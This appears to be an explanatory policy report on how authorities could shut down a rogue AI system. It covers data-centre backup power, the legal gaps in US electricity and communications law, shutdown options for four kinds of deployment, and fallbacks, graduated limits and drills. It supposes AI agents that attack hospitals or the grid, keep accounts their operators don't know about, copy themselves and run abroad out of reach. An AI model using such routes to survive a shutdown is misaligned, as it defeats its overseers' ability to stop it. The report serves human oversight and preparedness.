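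- **February 2025.** About 40 data centres switched to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to a blog post, Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid stability fears* (2026).
- **July 2026.** A line fault in Ashburn led data centres to switch to backup power, and demand on the grid fell almost instantly by more than 3,000 megawatts, as pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports. The generators ran only briefly, but ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026) calls it the largest drop in demand in the history of the American grid.

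After the 2026 event, the local utility, Dominion Energy, stressed that the data centres' own controls had disconnected them, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (2026). Nobody was trying to shut these sites down, but if Dominion had cut the supply on government orders, the same equipment would presumably have kept the computers running.

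Some future data centers may draw little power from the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with an announced capacity of about 10,600 megawatts. Several have run into difficulties, so developers may not build them all. To cut the power at those that open, officials would have to order the operator to stop its generators or the gas supplier to close a valve.

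Backup power is one of five weaknesses that Colgan and colleagues identify in a power-shutdown order. They also mention the difficulty of locating the agent, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Even when officials know which building to target, a utility usually cannot cut off one tenant without affecting the others. Police could enter the site and stop the generators, but once inside they could switch off the right computers directly, so cutting grid power would add little.

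Cutting the power could also harm other users of the grid. The 2026 event removed about 3% of the demand on PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and Washington, and lights flickered from Chicago to Boston and Miami. Disconnecting a single 100-megawatt site would cause about a thirtieth of that drop, but an order covering many sites might cause a similar one. A utility could reduce the supply in stages to protect the grid, but this would leave a dangerous system running longer.

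Electricity regulators are trying to prevent data centres from disconnecting suddenly. In May 2026 the organisation that sets reliability standards for the American grid issued a high-level alert about data centres that can cut their demand by hundreds of megawatts at once (Roberts 2026, *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*). Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon that would make data centres stay connected through brief disturbances. Such rules are sensible for the grid and need not conflict with a shutdown power if they exempt deliberate, planned disconnections.

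### What the federal statutes allow

States regulate most electricity sales to customers, and the utility's approved service rules list the grounds for disconnecting a customer, typically unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. These rules were not written for software that attacks a hospital in another state. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarises the Brown finding that electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that can suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away.

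The federal statutes that officials might use instead fit the problem poorly.

| Power | What it allows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | The Energy Secretary can order temporary connections, generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency | The listed measures supply power, and disconnection is not among them |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The Energy Secretary can order emergency measures to protect the grid once the president identifies a grid security emergency | The danger must be to the grid |
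| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president can close certain radio-emitting devices in a national emergency | It probably does not cover data centres that use optical fibre |
| Communications Act, section 606(d) | The president can close facilities for communication by wire or cable | It requires a war or a threat of war |

Officials normally use section 202(c) to prevent blackouts. *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (kilovar1959, 2026), a newsletter on the power industry, reports that by early July PJM had three times that year obtained the Energy Department's permission to call on standby generators. Government lawyers could argue that the power to order deliveries of electricity includes a power to divert them from a data centre. But after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, a court might well want clearer statutory language.

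Section 215A is more promising against an AI agent that attacks the power grid. The president would have to identify an emergency in writing, and the Secretary could then act without notice or a hearing, for 15 days at a time. The law covers malicious acts that use electronic communication to disrupt the systems the grid depends on, so it would not apply to an agent that attacked only hospitals. It is unclear whether an AI agent can act maliciously if no human intended the attack, but a judge would probably not block an order for that reason during a blackout.

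Section 606(d) is the closest match for network connections because the legal definition of wire communication includes cables and the equipment attached to them. A president could use it if a hostile state were directing the agent and the attack amounted to a threat of war. A president would have much more trouble using it if an American firm had lost control of its own software.

The power system is already under a national emergency, which President Trump declared in August 2026 over foreign-made electrical equipment, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. The declaration mentions rising demand from AI data centres, but the threat it identifies is insecure equipment, not what the data centres run.

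The Brown finding therefore holds for most emergencies, and the most likely exception is an attack on the grid. A shutdown order can be hard to carry out even where the equipment to cut power exists. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 that makes large new electricity users install equipment for cutting their supply during a shortage. Congress could authorise a similar disconnection for a dangerous AI system and protect a utility that obeys from lawsuits. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

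### Four systems compared

How much an order achieves depends mostly on who holds the model.

| System | Whom officials would order | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model that only its developer runs | The developer | Stops it, probably within hours |
| Customer's private deployment | The customer, then the data centre | Stops it slowly, if officials can find the machines |
| Published weights | Download sites and large cloud companies | Slows the spread but does not affect private copies |
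| System running abroad | A foreign government, or the owner if it is American | Stops it only if one of them cooperates |

A shutdown order is easiest to carry out when one company can withdraw the model everywhere. The developer should then search its records for outside accounts, because their passwords may still work after the model is off.

For a private deployment, preparation could save days. An isolation order would need a customer register, which could include the address of each data centre and a telephone number that someone answers at night. The licence could also give the developer the right to shut the deployment down remotely. Some customers would refuse this term, especially armed forces, for the reason the Pentagon gave in its dispute with Anthropic.

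Once a model's weights have been published, a shutdown order works best against the largest holders. Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to restricting what large data centres do, for example with off switches for chips. They gave a low readiness rating to monitoring or restricting consumer computers, which can run smaller models. Officials could therefore make a dangerous open model harder to use on a large scale but could not eliminate it. A cloud company can search its storage for exact copies of the weights, but the search would miss an adapted version.

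Governments would have only drastic options against a hostile system with copies worldwide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three: shutting down the internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth to damage electronics, and using specialised AI to fight the rogue system. The first two would disable much of what officials were trying to protect, so they make sense only for a threat far worse than the one Colgan and colleagues consider.

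Whether the United States can shut down a system abroad depends more on who owns the servers than on where they are. An American company can switch off its servers in Ireland from California, so an order to the company would normally be enough. If a foreign company owns the servers, the United States has to ask the government of the country where they are located. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point open around the clock to help each other preserve and collect evidence, but the contact point has no duty to shut down a server. China and Russia have not joined the treaty. American officials could meanwhile ask domestic networks to block the addresses an attack is coming from, which might give hospitals and utilities time to repair their defences.

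### Keeping services running

A shutdown does more damage as more services depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that losing a model could disrupt a firm's work overnight. Smaller firms are more exposed because they often depend on the same few frontier models and cannot afford alternatives. Security companies profit from such worries, but the June order against Anthropic showed that a model can become unavailable within hours.

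A fallback reduces the extra work a shutdown would cause. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors use a model to draft 1,000 patient summaries a day and spend three minutes correcting each one. Writing a summary by hand takes 15 minutes, so losing the model would add 200 hours of work a day, or eight hours each for 25 people. Switching to an older model whose drafts take six minutes to correct would add only 50 hours, or a day's work for about six people.

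The fallback for a model that is shut down has to be safe as well as convenient. An earlier version from the same developer is easiest to install but may share the fault that led to the shutdown. A rival's model probably won't, but a hospital, for example, would have to test it beforehand and pay for access it rarely uses. When lives depend on a task, such as setting drug doses or controlling a power station, staff should also know how to do it without any model.

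Graduated limits reduce the damage further. Under rules known in advance, American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13% (unless the session is nearly over) and close for the day at 20%. Officials might similarly first stop an AI agent from spending money or running code, then restrict it to a few vetted users, and only then switch it off. They have no equivalent of a share index for loss of control, so they would have to judge which step to take. Skipping the early steps would be justified if the system were actively copying itself.

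The hospital also needs to know who can switch a model off. When the model is part of a larger software package, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the hospital's technology chief should do it. The safest arrangement is to let either of them do it, since a mistaken pause at one hospital does little harm compared with waiting for an answer during an attack. Restarting the model should require both to agree.

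Drills would show which of these plans work. American utilities and government agencies already practise for attacks on the grid in GridEx, an exercise held every two years. An AI drill could start with a harmless test agent that has a few accounts its operators don't know about. The organisers would send a mock shutdown order on a Friday night and record how long the developer, the data centre and the network companies each took to respond. They would also count the hidden accounts that nobody found. A hospital could take part by switching to its fallback for an hour on a quiet day.

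The drill should include turning everything back on, because recovery can take much longer than the original interruption. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some hospitals and airlines needed days to recover.
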